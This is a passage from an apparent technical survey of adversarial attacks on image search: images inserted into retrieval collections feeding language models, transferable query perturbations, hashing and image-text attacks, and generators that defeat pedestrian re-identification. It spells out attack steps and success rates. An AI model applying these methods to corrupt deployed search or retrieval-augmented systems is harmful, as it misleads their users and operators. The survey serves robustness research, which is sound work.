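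If the search combines image and caption, an accurate caption lowers an irrelevant image's rank. To compensate, Ju and colleagues raise the image's similarity to the query to 0.3 above that of the best existing record. This margin was not enough for unfamiliar queries. They inserted their finished images into the collection of another dataset, WebQA, and searched it with the same retrieval networks. At least one inserted image reached the top three for 85 to 99% of queries when the search used only images, but for 18 to 27% when image and caption counted equally. In the original collection, giving captions more weight also made the search find less of the correct evidence.

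Ordinary image processing did little to stop the same attack. Of 100 successful cases, 98 images still reached the top three after JPEG compression and 97 after slight blurring. Shrinking the images to 90% and enlarging them again reduced the number to 79.

Re-ranking can lower the rank of a hub by detecting that it is similar to many queries. Query-bank normalization, a method designed for natural hubs, compares each top result with a stored set of typical queries and lowers its score if it is similar to many of them. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to their general hubs, the share of queries with the hub in first place fell from 85.1% to 0%, and the share with it in the top ten fell to 12.2%. With a faster version of the method, the hub still reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

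Hubs aimed at one subject mostly escaped the penalty, because few of the stored queries concern that subject. Hubs aimed at a cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of their intended queries. The full method also has to update its calculations whenever somebody adds an image, and it doesn't penalize a new hub until it has done so.

Another re-ranking method searches with several rewordings of a question and merges the resulting lists. Ju and colleagues tested it with three rewordings and report only how often an inserted image was retrieved and the answer was also wrong. For images aimed at a single query, that rate fell from 77.6% to 60.1%. Every rewording kept the user's original picture as part of the query, which probably limited how much the ranking could change.

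## Transfer to unseen image search systems

An untargeted attack on a query image only has to stop the search from returning the right results, while a targeted attack has to make it return the results for a chosen target image. An attacker who has the victim model can usually do either, but when the perturbation has to transfer, success depends heavily on which one the attacker attempts.

Suppose that on an unseen network, a query has a similarity of 0.8 to its true matches and 0 to the target image's matches. A perturbation changes both similarities to 0.2. If some unrelated gallery images reach 0.3, they rank above both sets of matches, so the perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

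### Searching with a disguised picture

Tolias and colleagues designed their targeted attack to protect privacy. A photographer may want to check whether a search engine has indexed a private photograph, but not want to upload it because the search engine may store uploaded pictures. The photographer could instead upload a picture of a flower, perturbed to return the same results as the photograph.

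The tested search networks first resize the picture. Convolutional layers then produce an activation tensor, a stack of grids (channels) that each record how strongly one visual feature appears at each position. A pooling step condenses each channel to a single number, such as its maximum or average, and these numbers form the embedding. Some systems also apply whitening, which re-centres and rescales the embedding.

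The attacker starts from the flower and minimizes

L = (mismatch with the target image) + λ · (change to the flower)

Tolias and colleagues measure the mismatch in three ways:

- The descriptor loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. To compute it, the attacker has to assume a pooling method.
- The tensor loss is the mean squared difference between the two activation tensors. If the tensors are identical, the embeddings match under any pooling method. But the tensor also records where each feature appears, and outlines of the target image can show up in the disguised picture.
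- The histogram loss compares how often each activation strength occurs in a channel and ignores position.

For example, a channel might have the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 at four positions for one picture and 3, 0, 1 and 0 for another. The histograms are the same, so max pooling gives 3 for both pictures and average pooling gives 1, although the tensors differ.

Most of the experiments set λ to 0, which places no limit on the change to the flower. In one test with this setting on AlexNet, an early image classifier, the disguised pictures reached an average similarity of 0.990 to their target images, with a typical pixel change of about 34 on the 0 to 255 scale. With λ at 10, the change fell to about 7 and the similarity to 0.767. A large change is acceptable because the picture only has to hide the target image, but it makes the attack hard to compare with attacks that limit the pixel change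 to 8 or 16.

### Unknown pooling and unknown resolution

If the attacker has the network's convolutional layers, not knowing the pooling method weakens the attack only slightly. The next table gives results for AlexNet on RParis, a revised benchmark of Paris landmark photographs. The first column of figures shows the mAP when the target images are the queries, and the others show how much it drops when the disguised images are used instead.

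| Pooling in the victim model | mAP, target images | Change, attacker assumes generalized mean | Change, histogram loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized mean | 41.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Maximum | 37.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 32.9 | −4.4 | −0.1 |
| Regional maximum | 44.1 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Weighted sum | 38.2 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

A wrong guess about resolution costs more. Perturbations consist largely of fine detail, which shrinking a picture alters, and different programs for shrinking pictures alter it differently. Tolias and colleagues therefore compute the loss at several resolutions and blur the picture each time before shrinking it, so that the attack can't depend on detail that shrinking would destroy. The next table shows the effect on RParis with a ResNet-18 and the histogram loss:

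| Longest side of the picture in the search | mAP, target images | Change without blurring | Change with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels (original) | 46.9 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 768 pixels | 48.0 | −7.2 | −6.0 |
| 512 pixels | 49.7 | −20.7 | −11.9 |

On the Holidays photo dataset, blurring reduced the loss at 512 pixels from 17.1 points to 4.9. A wrong resolution caused a larger loss when the attacker had also ignored whitening. On AlexNet at 768 pixels, the disguised pictures lost 0.8 points without whitening and 5.1 points with it.

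### A network the attacker does not have

To attack an unseen network, Tolias and colleagues computed the disguised pictures on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together and submitted them to VGG-16.

| Dataset | mAP on VGG-16, target images | mAP on VGG-16, disguised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ROxford (Oxford landmarks) | 38.1 | 3.2 |
| RParis | 54.0 | 6.6 |
| Holidays | 85.7 | 13.1 |
| Copydays (altered copies of photographs) | 80.0 | 7.1 |

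The drop of 34.9 points on ROxford is a failure for this targeted attack, because the search no longer returns the results it would return for the target image. The same drop would be a success in an untargeted attack. On the two surrogates, the same attack images lost at most 5.5 points.

Tolias and colleagues conclude that transfer to an unseen network is harder in retrieval than in classification. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they cite earlier work on classifiers but ran no classification test of their own. Their surrogates were also poor search networks, with mAPs of 26.9 and about 22 on ROxford, and other surrogates might have done better.

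The attack also had a harder goal than an untargeted attack on a classifier, which succeeds with any wrong label. A disguised picture has to be close enough to the target image to reproduce its search results. Tolias and colleagues give no mAP for the unperturbed flower, so it is unclear whether the disguised pictures moved part of the way towards their targets on VGG-16 or not at all. All three networks were ImageNet classifiers without their final layers, so training a network for search can't have caused the failure. The difficulty of the goal is a more likely cause.

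### One perturbation for any query

Li and colleagues compute universal perturbations for the easier, untargeted attack. They sort groups of images by distance from each training picture and reverse that order. They then adjust the perturbation to move the actual ranking towards the reversed one, giving the top positions the most weight. They train the perturbation on one collection of photographs and test it on others, so the queries and galleries are new.

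These perturbations were also tested on other networks. The table gives the average share of the clean retrieval scores that the perturbation removed. On the diagonal, the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate but a different pooling method.

| Architecture of the surrogate | On AlexNet | On VGG-16 | On ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35–38% | 11–14% | 8–12% |
| VGG-16 | 15–16% | 60–66% | 18–20% |
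| ResNet-101 | 14–16% | 20–24% | 58–68% |

Perturbations computed on the victim itself removed 48 to 68% of its mAP, so a different pooling method weakens the attack only slightly here as well, while a different architecture removes most of the effect. AlexNet is the worst surrogate for the two larger networks, which adds to the doubt about using it to attack VGG-16. A 20% loss would lower an mAP of 60 to 48, so most queries would still return useful results.

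Picture size again made a large difference. When Li and colleagues randomly resized the training pictures to between 256 and 1,024 pixels, the losses were 57% on an AlexNet model and 64% on a VGG-16 model. With a fixed size of 362 pixels, the losses were 17% and 26%.

An attacker who can send queries to the victim can train a copy of it. Li and colleagues submit images to the victim, divide each list of results into sections and take one image from each section. They train the copy to rank those images in the same order, then refine it on the top results. Perturbations computed on such copies lowered the score of an AlexNet model by 40% and that of a VGG-16 model by 45%. These reductions were 7 and 16 percentage points larger than those from perturbations computed on the matching ImageNet networks. The method assumes the attacker knows the victim's architecture.

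Li and colleagues submitted 100 perturbed landmark photographs to Google Images. On average, 62.85% of the results for the original photograph were missing from the results for the perturbed one. Li and colleagues report no control with random noise or ordinary recompression, so the adversarial perturbation may account for only part of this figure.

### Search with binary codes

Large image collections often store a short binary code for each picture, because computers can compare such codes very quickly. This technique is called hashing. The network computes K numbers z and keeps only their signs, so the code h consists of K values of +1 or −1. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions in which their codes differ:

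D(x, y) = (K − h(x) · h(y)) / 2

If two 64-bit codes agree in 60 positions, h(x) · h(y) is 56 and the distance is 4.

*You See What I Want You to See* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) studies targeted transfer between hashing networks. The attacker perturbs a picture so that it matches images of a chosen class. The distance between two images is the same whichever one is the query, so a perturbed picture in the collection will also appear when users search with images of that class.

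Binary codes complicate the attack, partly because the sign function, like a rank, gives PGD no useful gradient. Attackers therefore use the values from before the sign step or replace the sign function with a smooth curve, tanh(βz). A larger β brings the curve closer to the sign function but also flattens it away from zero. At z = 0.5, the slope is 0.79 for β = 1 and only 0.002 for β = 10.

Keeping only the sign also discards information that matters for transfer. For example, a perturbation might move one number from −0.4 to 0.1 on the surrogate, which flips the bit. If the same perturbation moves the number from −0.4 to −0.1 on the victim, the bit stays the same even though the number moved 60% as far.

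Most possible codes belong to no picture. Xiao and Wang's system returns only images within a distance of 5. With 64-bit codes, only about 8.3 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible codes lie that close to any given one. A search with a perturbed picture that misses its target will therefore probably return nothing, which counts as success for an untargeted attack but failure for a targeted one. Xiao and Wang also report results for an attack that repeatedly queries the victim instead of relying on transfer. With a budget of 32, it succeeded in 99.6 to 99.9% of untargeted attempts and at most 0.5% of targeted ones. Once the picture's code reaches an empty region, the search returns nothing and the attacker can no longer tell which changes help.

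The transfer tests used six hashing networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, again with a perturbation budget of 32. An attack succeeded if the perturbed picture retrieved at least ten images of the chosen class. The tests separated ordinary pairs of source picture and target image from "vulnerable" pairs, whose hash codes were 6 to 18 bits apart on the surrogate before the attack. The table also gives results for a similar targeted test on ordinary classifiers. All figures are averages over unseen networks.

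| Attack | Hashing, ordinary pairs | Hashing, vulnerable pairs | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.5% | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Randomly resized inputs | 0.5% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| Randomly resized inputs with momentum | 0.9% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Xiao and Wang's attack | 1.8% | 16.9% | 4.7% |

Xiao and Wang's own attack looks for a perturbed picture that still matches the target image after the attacker adds random noise to it. They reason that a picture that tolerates noise lies well inside the region that matches the target, and that this region is more likely to overlap with the corresponding region on another network.

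These results show that the targeted goal explains much of the difficulty of transfer that Tolias and colleagues attributed to retrieval. Xiao and Wang contrast a success rate of under 1% for hashing with about 10% for classifiers, but the 10% figure comes from a favourable case, a strong attack between two networks of the same family. On average, classifiers were only about two to five times as easy to attack as hashing networks, and targeted transfer mostly failed on both. The success criteria also differ, because an attack on a classifier has to obtain one label, while an attack on the search has to retrieve ten images from within five bits.

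The vulnerable pairs matter in practice because an advertiser can choose which searches to target. In one of Xiao and Wang's examples, the class closest to an advertisement for beer or soda was "lotion", because most pictures of lotion show bottles.

Some attacks aim at a code that represents a whole class instead of the code of one target image. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing Based Retrieval* (2020) builds this anchor code by majority vote at each position across the codes of the class's images, which minimizes its average distance to them. In *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021), perturbations that aimed at an anchor code on an AlexNet hashing network changed the targeted score on a VGG-11 network by only 0.47 points, while perturbations from a trained generator raised it by 8.84 points. The generator's perturbations also worked about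 equally well on codes of other lengths when the architecture stayed the same.

Two attacks from 2025 use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, use one to shift a picture towards the target. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiffHash*, convert the picture into the diffusion model's internal representation. They adjust this until the picture's code approaches one derived from a written description of the target image, and then turn it back into a picture. They compared the attacks on five unseen network architectures, using an mAP that counts results as correct if they share a label with the target image:

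| Attack | Targeted mAP on unseen networks |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7–8.7% |
| Anchor code (2020) | 10.6–12.2% |
| Trained generator (2021) | 42.2–49.1% |
| HUANG (2025) | 34.1–51.4% |
| DiffHash (2025) | 61.1–67.3% |

These figures look far better than Xiao and Wang's, but the test is easier because it ranks the first 5,000 results and has no distance threshold, so a picture that moves only part of the way still raises the score. The result also depends heavily on the setup, since the generator's gain here is much larger than the 8.84 points in its original test. The comparison has a nominal budget of 8, but DiffHash's published algorithm has no step that limits the change to each pixel. A diffusion model guided by a description of the target could add the target's real visual features to the picture, and other networks would recognize those too.

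### Search between images and text

CLIP-type networks let users search for captions with a picture or for pictures with a caption. An attacker can alter the picture, the caption or both. Co-Attack, an early method from 2022, perturbs both together. The Set-level Guidance Attack of 2023 improved transfer by using several versions of each picture and several matching captions, so that the perturbation depends less on any one pair.

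Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, propose an attack called RAO, which has a perturbation budget of only 2 for the picture and may change one word of the caption. The attacker alters the caption first, trying replacements of similar meaning for every word. The attacker then scores each altered caption for its similarity to the whole picture and to five overlapping parts of it, and keeps the least similar one.

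The attacker then perturbs the picture in ten rounds:

1. Compute the gradient of a loss that moves the picture away from its own captions and towards the altered captions of other pictures. Average it over random crops, shifts, noise and changes of size.
2. Mix this gradient with those from earlier rounds, using random weights, to obtain ten candidate directions.
3. Try a small step in each direction, and keep those that score better than the unperturbed picture.
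4. Compute a new gradient at the current picture and at each point kept, add up the resulting steps, and apply the budget.

The aim is to avoid a single path that suits only the surrogate. The table shows results on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, for attacks computed on a CLIP vision transformer. Each cell gives the attack success rate at the first result, first for picture-to-caption search and then for caption-to-picture search. ALBEF and TCL are image-text networks trained with different methods from CLIP.

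| Attack | CLIP ResNet-101 | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack (2022) | 28.6 / 40.3% | 9.9 / 24.2% | 11.2 / 25.6% |
| Set-level guidance (2023) | 41.0 / 48.1% | 12.4 / 27.7% | 16.4 / 30.7% |
| HQA-VLAttack, best earlier average | 74.1 / 77.2% | 25.1 / 42.0% | 24.7 / 44.0% |
| RAO (2026) | 83.5 / 84.7% | 32.0 / 49.9% | 33.8 / 53.0% |

All four attacks succeed at least 94% of the time on the surrogate. RAO transfers best in every pairing that Shen and colleagues tested, but part of its advantage may come from extra computation. One round of RAO needs up to eleven gradient calculations at different points, while one round of ordinary PGD needs one.

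The choice of surrogate model affects transfer as much as the attack method does. Perturbations computed on ALBEF succeeded on the CLIP vision transformer in 62.3% of picture-to-caption searches and 69.9% of caption-to-picture searches. When the perturbations were computed on the CLIP vision transformer and tested on ALBEF, the rates were 32.0% and 49.9%.

Much of the success comes from the changed word. Shen and colleagues separated the two parts of the attack for transfer from CLIP to TCL:

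| What the attacker changes | Picture to caption | Caption to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 13.9% | 18.7% |
| Caption only | 20.1% | 40.4% |
| Both | 33.8% | 53.0% |

The first row is the relevant one for image perturbations. At a budget of 2, perturbing the image alone defeats fewer than one in five searches on TCL. The joint result assumes a more powerful attacker, because when a user searches with an image, the stored items are captions, and the attacker has to alter both the query and the gallery. Replacing a word may also change what the caption describes, in which case a different result is not necessarily a mistake.

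### Perturbed queries that combine a picture and a question

Some systems search with a picture and a written question together and pass the results to a language model. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) perturbs only the user's picture, unlike attacks that insert images into the collection. The system forms its query by adding the embeddings of the picture and the question. The attack first moves this sum away from a caption of the original picture and towards the caption of a very dissimilar picture. It then moves the sum away from the question and towards a passage that belongs to the dissimilar picture.

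Luo and colleagues computed this perturbation on the victim's own encoder, so their main results are white-box. They also tested X-Transfer, a universal perturbation released earlier by other researchers, at the same budget of 8. The table shows the share of queries with a useful passage in the first five results.

| Encoder and question set | Clean | X-Transfer | HV-Attack (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
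| CLIP ViT-L/14, OK-VQA | 50.6% | 48.1% | 14.0% |
| The same encoder, fine-tuned for retrieval | 74.6% | 72.7% | 31.8% |
| SigLIP, InfoSeek | 44.5% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| CLIP ViT-H, InfoSeek | 43.3% | 13.5% | 2.3% |

The ready-made X-Transfer perturbation hardly affected two encoders but removed almost half of the useful results on SigLIP and more than two thirds on CLIP ViT-H. White-box perturbations can spoil the search on all four encoders, so the small effect on the first two does not simply mean that the system does not use the picture. Luo and colleagues do not specify which surrogate encoders X-Transfer used. If these included SigLIP or CLIP ViT-H, the larger effect on that encoder would not be transfer to an unseen network. The two question sets also use different collections, one of text passages and the other of images with text.

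Fine-tuning offers some protection. A simpler white-box attack, which only separates the picture from its caption, cut the share of successful searches from 50.6% to 12.8% on the original CLIP encoder, but only from 74.6% to 56.9% on the fine-tuned one. Random noise had little effect on the fine-tuned encoder even at a budget of 64, so the adversarial perturbations do more than degrade the picture.

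### DINOv2 and unseen image processing

Many recent image search systems use DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) attacks the encoder's features directly, because the same encoder also serves classification and other tasks. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features after subtracting the average over many images from both. The subtraction matters when all the features share a large common part. For instance, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their average, (10, 0), is subtracted.

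In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on DINOv2 image search with the easy ROxford queries. With a budget of only 3, PGD lowered mAP from 84.46 to 0.46. They then processed the perturbed queries before the search, which the attacker did not know about. The table compares PGD with a momentum attack and with the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which averages gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image.

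| Processing before the search | mAP, no attack | PGD | Momentum | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mirror image | 85.5 | 82.0 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 84.6 | 82.7 | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 82.1 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 75.0 |

Mirroring the query undoes almost all the damage from PGD, even though the attacker has the exact network. A perturbation can therefore fail on a deployed system because of a processing step, whatever encoder the system uses. SIA survives mirroring and compression much better, which is consistent with the benefit Li and colleagues got from random resizing. Even SIA mostly fails against blur, but the attacker in this test did not expect blur. An attacker who expected it could blur the picture during the attack, as Tolias and colleagues did to cope with unknown resolutions.

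Evidence on transfer to DINOv2 from other encoders comes from a different task, the detection of AI-generated images. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), perturbations computed on CLIP or Swin, another vision transformer, succeeded against a DINOv2 detector in 8 to 10% of cases. Those computed on DINOv2 succeeded in 31% of cases on CLIP and 28% on Swin. Attacks on image search might likewise transfer better from DINOv2 as a surrogate than to it as a target, but a detector makes a yes-or-no decision, and the same perturbations could affect a ranking quite differently.

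## Transfer between person re-identification models and camera datasets

A re-identification system matches pedestrians across a particular set of cameras, such as those in a railway station. An outsider who wants to disrupt its rankings must craft perturbations on a surrogate model. The system may have a different architecture from the surrogate, and its developers probably trained it on images from other cameras, showing other people in different light and from different angles. Studies of classifiers usually vary only the architecture and train both networks on the same images. Re-identification researchers test the effects of architecture and cameras separately because a change of cameras lowers a model's accuracy even without an attack and might also weaken a perturbation.

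Many attackers of person re-identification models train a generator once instead of running PGD on every image. Cameras record many images of each passer-by, and a trained generator can perturb a new one in a single pass, without computing gradients. Because the generator is trained on thousands of images, its perturbations can't depend on the details of any one of them, and attackers hope they will also work on images from other cameras.

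### One generator on other datasets and models

*Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (Wang et al., 2020) also tests its mis-ranking generator on AlignedReID models trained on datasets other than the generator's own, again with a budget of 16. The table's clean scores for DukeMTMC and MSMT17 are the AlignedReID scores reported in *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (Subramanyam, 2023).

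| Generator trained on | Victim trained on | Clean rank-1 | Rank-1 after attack | Share of clean score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 (white-box) | 91.8% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 61.5% | 4.9% | 8% |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 80.5% | 17.7% | 22% |
| CUHK03 | Market-1501 | 91.8% | 34.3% | 37% |
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | 67.6% | 35.1% | 52% |

Wang and colleagues state that the cross-dataset attack is almost as good as the white-box attack, which fairly describes the CUHK03 result but not the other three. On MSMT17, which they consider the closest to real surveillance, the model kept about half of its accuracy.

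The direction of transfer also matters. The generator trained on Market-1501 did far more damage on CUHK03 than the one trained on CUHK03 did on Market-1501. Subramanyam found a similar asymmetry when attacking OSNet with a different generator. Training the generator on Market-1501 lowered OSNet's rank-1 accuracy on the much larger MSMT17 from 74.9% to 60.4%, while training it on MSMT17 lowered accuracy on Market-1501 from 94.2% to 39.5%. A large and varied training set probably helps the attacker, although the datasets also differ in difficulty.

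For transfer to other models, Wang and colleagues kept AlignedReID on Market-1501 as the surrogate. In the last three rows of the next table, both the architecture and the dataset are new:

| Victim model | Dataset | Clean rank-1 | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACNN | Market-1501 | 90.6% | 0.9% | 14.8% |
| LSRO | Market-1501 | 89.9% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| PCB | Market-1501 | 88.6% | 5.0% | 31.7% |
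| HACNN | CUHK03 | 48.0% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| LSRO | DukeMTMC | 72.0% | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| MuDeep (4,000 pixels perturbed) | CUHK03 | 32.1% | 0.1% | 19.4% |

PCB was the most resistant model. It combines the embeddings of the query and its mirror image, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extra processing may improve resistance.

Oddly, HACNN kept 16% of its clean score after the transferred attack on Market-1501, the surrogate's own dataset, but only 8% on CUHK03, where the attacker knew less. The models trained on CUHK03 were much less accurate to begin with, and a weak model may lose its few correct matches after almost any perturbation. Testing the CUHK03 models with random noise at the same budget could check this explanation.

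Wang and colleagues compared adversarial noise with random noise using AlignedReID on Market-1501 at a budget of 40. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 91.8% to 81.9% with Gaussian noise, 51.1% with uniform noise and 39.7% with adversarial noise. The adversarial noise apparently covered only part of each image, because the full-size version at the same budget lowered accuracy to 0.0%. Strong random noise alone can cause much of the damage. It should cause less at a budget of 16, but without a control at that budget, it is unclear how much of the drop to 34.3% or 35.1% across datasets is due to the adversarial pattern.

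The perturbation budget also strongly affects the attack itself. In the white-box case, the generator reduced rank-1 accuracy to 1.4% at a budget of 16, but only to 24.4% at a budget of 10. Most later work uses a budget of 8.

Wang and colleagues found no public re-identification service to attack, so they uploaded perturbed pictures of people with backpacks to a Baidu service that lists a pedestrian's attributes. The service no longer listed the backpacks. The paper shows six successful examples, with perturbation budgets from 20 to 40, but gives no success rate.

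### Training against an imitation of the unseen victim

A generator trained against one surrogate learns to exploit that surrogate's peculiarities. Meta-learning is meant to prevent this by holding out some data or networks during training and using them to check each update. Suppose one update lowers the similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings from 0.8 to 0.1 on the surrogate but only to 0.7 on a held-out network. Another lowers it to 0.4 on the surrogate and 0.5 on the held-out network. Ordinary training favours the first update, while meta-learning favours the second because it works better on the held-out network.

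Subramanyam uses meta-learning with a held-back dataset. In each round, the attacker updates the generator on Market-1501, then corrects it according to how well the updated version works on MSMT17. The surrogate network stays the same. To improve transfer to unseen architectures, Subramanyam also darkens the pixels to which the surrogate is most sensitive before passing the image to the generator. The next table shows the effect of meta-learning without this mask, at a budget of 16, when the generator attacks models trained on DukeMTMC, which was not used to train the generator.

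| Surrogate | Victim | Clean rank-1 | Without meta-learning | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 24.9% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MLFN | 81.1% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-50 | HACNN | 80.1% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| AlignedReID | AlignedReID | 80.5% | 21.1% | 5.7% |
| AlignedReID | PCB | 84.5% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| AlignedReID | HACNN | 80.1% | 21.9% | 6.6% |

Meta-learning helped in most cases but could not make up for an unsuitable surrogate. Subramanyam suggests that HACNN resisted the ResNet-50 attack partly because it has different building blocks, but these did not protect it when AlignedReID was the surrogate. Adding the mask to meta-learning made little difference, improving the AlignedReID attack on HACNN by about one point and weakening the attacks on the other two victims.

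The comparison somewhat favours meta-learning, because only the meta-learned generator used images from MSMT17. Subramanyam also cites a test of whether extra data is enough. Adding the PersonX dataset to the training of Wang and colleagues' generator weakened its attack, so that PCB's rank-1 accuracy on DukeMTMC was 51.4% instead of 45.4%. Subramanyam's generator, which used PersonX for meta-learning, reduced accuracy to 31.7% with a perturbation budget of only 8.

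The meta transferable generative attack (MTGA), which Bian and colleagues published in 2024, holds back networks as well as data. The attacker has three networks trained on DukeMTMC, including a vision transformer, and pictures from DukeMTMC, CUHK03 and MSMT17. Let θ stand for the generator's weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose two of the networks and a batch of pictures for each. One network acts as the surrogate and the other as the unseen victim.
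2. Perturb the surrogate's pictures and compute a loss L₁ that falls as their embeddings move away from the clean ones. Take a trial step, θ′ = θ − η∇L₁(θ), where η is the step size.
3. Use the trial generator to perturb the pretend victim's pictures. In 80% of cases, erase the perturbation from a random fifth of the picture, so that the generator can't depend on one region.
4. Alter the pretend victim's normalization layers, which rescale values using averages stored during training. Mixing these averages with those of another dataset imitates a network trained on other cameras.
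5. Compute the loss L₂(θ′) on the altered victim.
6. After five such tasks, return to the original weights and update them with θ ← θ − α∇(average of L₂(θ′)), where α is another step size.

Training therefore does not reward a trial step that harms only the surrogate. The attacker needs the extra networks and more training time (11.2 hours, compared with 4.0 for a simple generator), but perturbing a picture afterwards takes no longer.

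Bian and colleagues tested MTGA with a perturbation budget of 8 on eight re-identification models not used in its training. In the hardest test, the target models were trained on Market-1501 and the queries came from VIPeR, another pedestrian dataset, so the attacker had seen neither the models nor either dataset. The table gives the average mAP. For this comparison, Bian and colleagues retrained Wang's generator on one surrogate model.

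| What is new to the attacker | Clean | Wang's generator | Three surrogates, no meta-learning | MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 65.0% | 17.5% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Architecture and dataset | 76.7% | 43.1% | 27.6% | 23.3% |
| Architecture and dataset, with queries from a third dataset | 38.0% | 24.5% | 20.2% | 18.5% |

MTGA removed 88% of the clean mAP in the easiest test, 70% in the second and 51% in the hardest. In the hardest test (last row), the models cope badly with new cameras even without an attack. Their clean mAP there is 38.0%, the lowest of the three, so the perturbation accounts for a smaller part of the failure.

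Most of MTGA's advantage comes from its additional networks and data. In the second test, a basic generator with one surrogate reduced mAP to 45.8%. Training on all three networks and datasets together lowered this to 27.6%, and meta-learning lowered it by another 4.3 points. This comparison is better evidence about the value of meta-learning than Subramanyam's, because it covers more victims and gives both generators the same networks and data.

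Retrained with a budget of 8 instead of the 16 used for the 2020 results, Wang's generator left more than half of the average mAP intact when both the architecture and the dataset were new.

### One pattern for every pedestrian

An attacker can also do without a generator and add the same pattern to every query. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, computed such universal perturbations from 800 training pictures with a budget of 10. Their main loss is a smooth approximation of average precision, so the attacker can use gradients to disrupt the whole ranked list. To improve transfer, they add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels in the perturbed picture. This penalty does not involve the surrogate at all. It discourages fine-grained noise, which is more likely to suit one particular network. The next table shows the share of the clean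 mAP that each version removed:

| Surrogate and victim | Class loss | Ranked-list loss | Ranked-list loss with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, white-box, DukeMTMC | 84.4% | 98.5% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, DukeMTMC | 29.8% | 33.6% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet to SENet-154, Market-1501 | 12.9% | 24.4% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 on MSMT17 to DenseNet-121 on Market-1501 | 27.9% | 29.6% | 82.9% |

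The smoothness penalty slightly weakens the white-box attack but greatly improves transfer, and it matters far more here than the choice between a class loss and a ranking loss. In one case, a smooth pattern computed on ResNet-50 removed 97.1% of SENet-154's mAP and 93.2% of ResNet-50's. A pattern that works better on another network than on its source probably exploits a general weakness. A random smooth pattern of the same strength would be a useful control. When Bian and colleagues retrained the attack with a budget of 8, it was weaker, removing 69% of the average mAP when only the architecture was new and 48% when the dataset was also new.

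### Transformers and vision-language models

The victims in the early studies were mostly convolutional networks. Newer re-identification models often use vision transformers, and some start from CLIP. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) uses a CLIP-type model to guide the generator. Its attack, AP-Attack, relies on the fact that every pedestrian can be described with the same few attributes:

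1. Five small networks learn to turn a picture's embedding into invented "words" for the clothes on the upper and lower body, the hairstyle, the shoes and anything the person carries. A fixed sentence combines these words into a description of the person.
2. The generator perturbs the picture, and the five networks produce a new word for each attribute.
3. A triplet loss pushes each new word away from the original and towards the least similar word in the training batch. A similar loss works on the surrogate's embeddings.

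The next table gives the mAP of models trained on Market-1501 after each of three attacks with a perturbation budget of 8. None of the attack generators was trained on Market-1501 images.

| Victim model | Clean | Wang's generator, retrained | MTGA (2024) | AP-Attack (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSRO (DenseNet) | 77.2% | 36.7% | 14.2% | 11.1% |
| BOT (ResNet) | 85.4% | 46.3% | 24.3% | 22.0% |
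| TransReID (transformer) | 86.6% | 65.2% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| PAT (transformer) | 78.4% | 63.4% | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| CLIP-ReID (vision-language) | 89.6% | not tested | 46.8% | 32.7% |

The two transformers kept about 45% of their clean mAP under AP-Attack, whereas LSRO kept 14%. MTGA was no more effective than AP-Attack against them, even though one of its surrogates was a vision transformer. Swin Transformers also kept more accuracy than a DenseNet under the residual attack by Peng and colleagues. Transformers seem harder to attack by transfer, but these attacks still removed more than half of TransReID's mAP, at half the budget that Wang and colleagues used in 2020.

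The CLIP-ReID result for AP-Attack is weaker evidence of transfer because the encoder that guides the attack's generator is itself a CLIP-ReID model, trained on DukeMTMC. MTGA, whose surrogates included no model so closely related to the victim model, reduced CLIP-ReID's rank-1 accuracy from 95.5% to 53.7%, while AP-Attack reduced it to 40.8%.

The extra encoder also accounts for much of AP-Attack's overall success. With the surrogate alone, the generator left eight victim models with an average mAP of 45.8%. Adding a loss on the CLIP-ReID image embedding lowered this to 27.9%. Using the text embedding of the whole sentence instead gave 25.9%, and using the separate attributes gave 21.2%. The attribute words help, but adding a second, differently trained encoder is enough to get nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

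### Visible-light and infrared cameras

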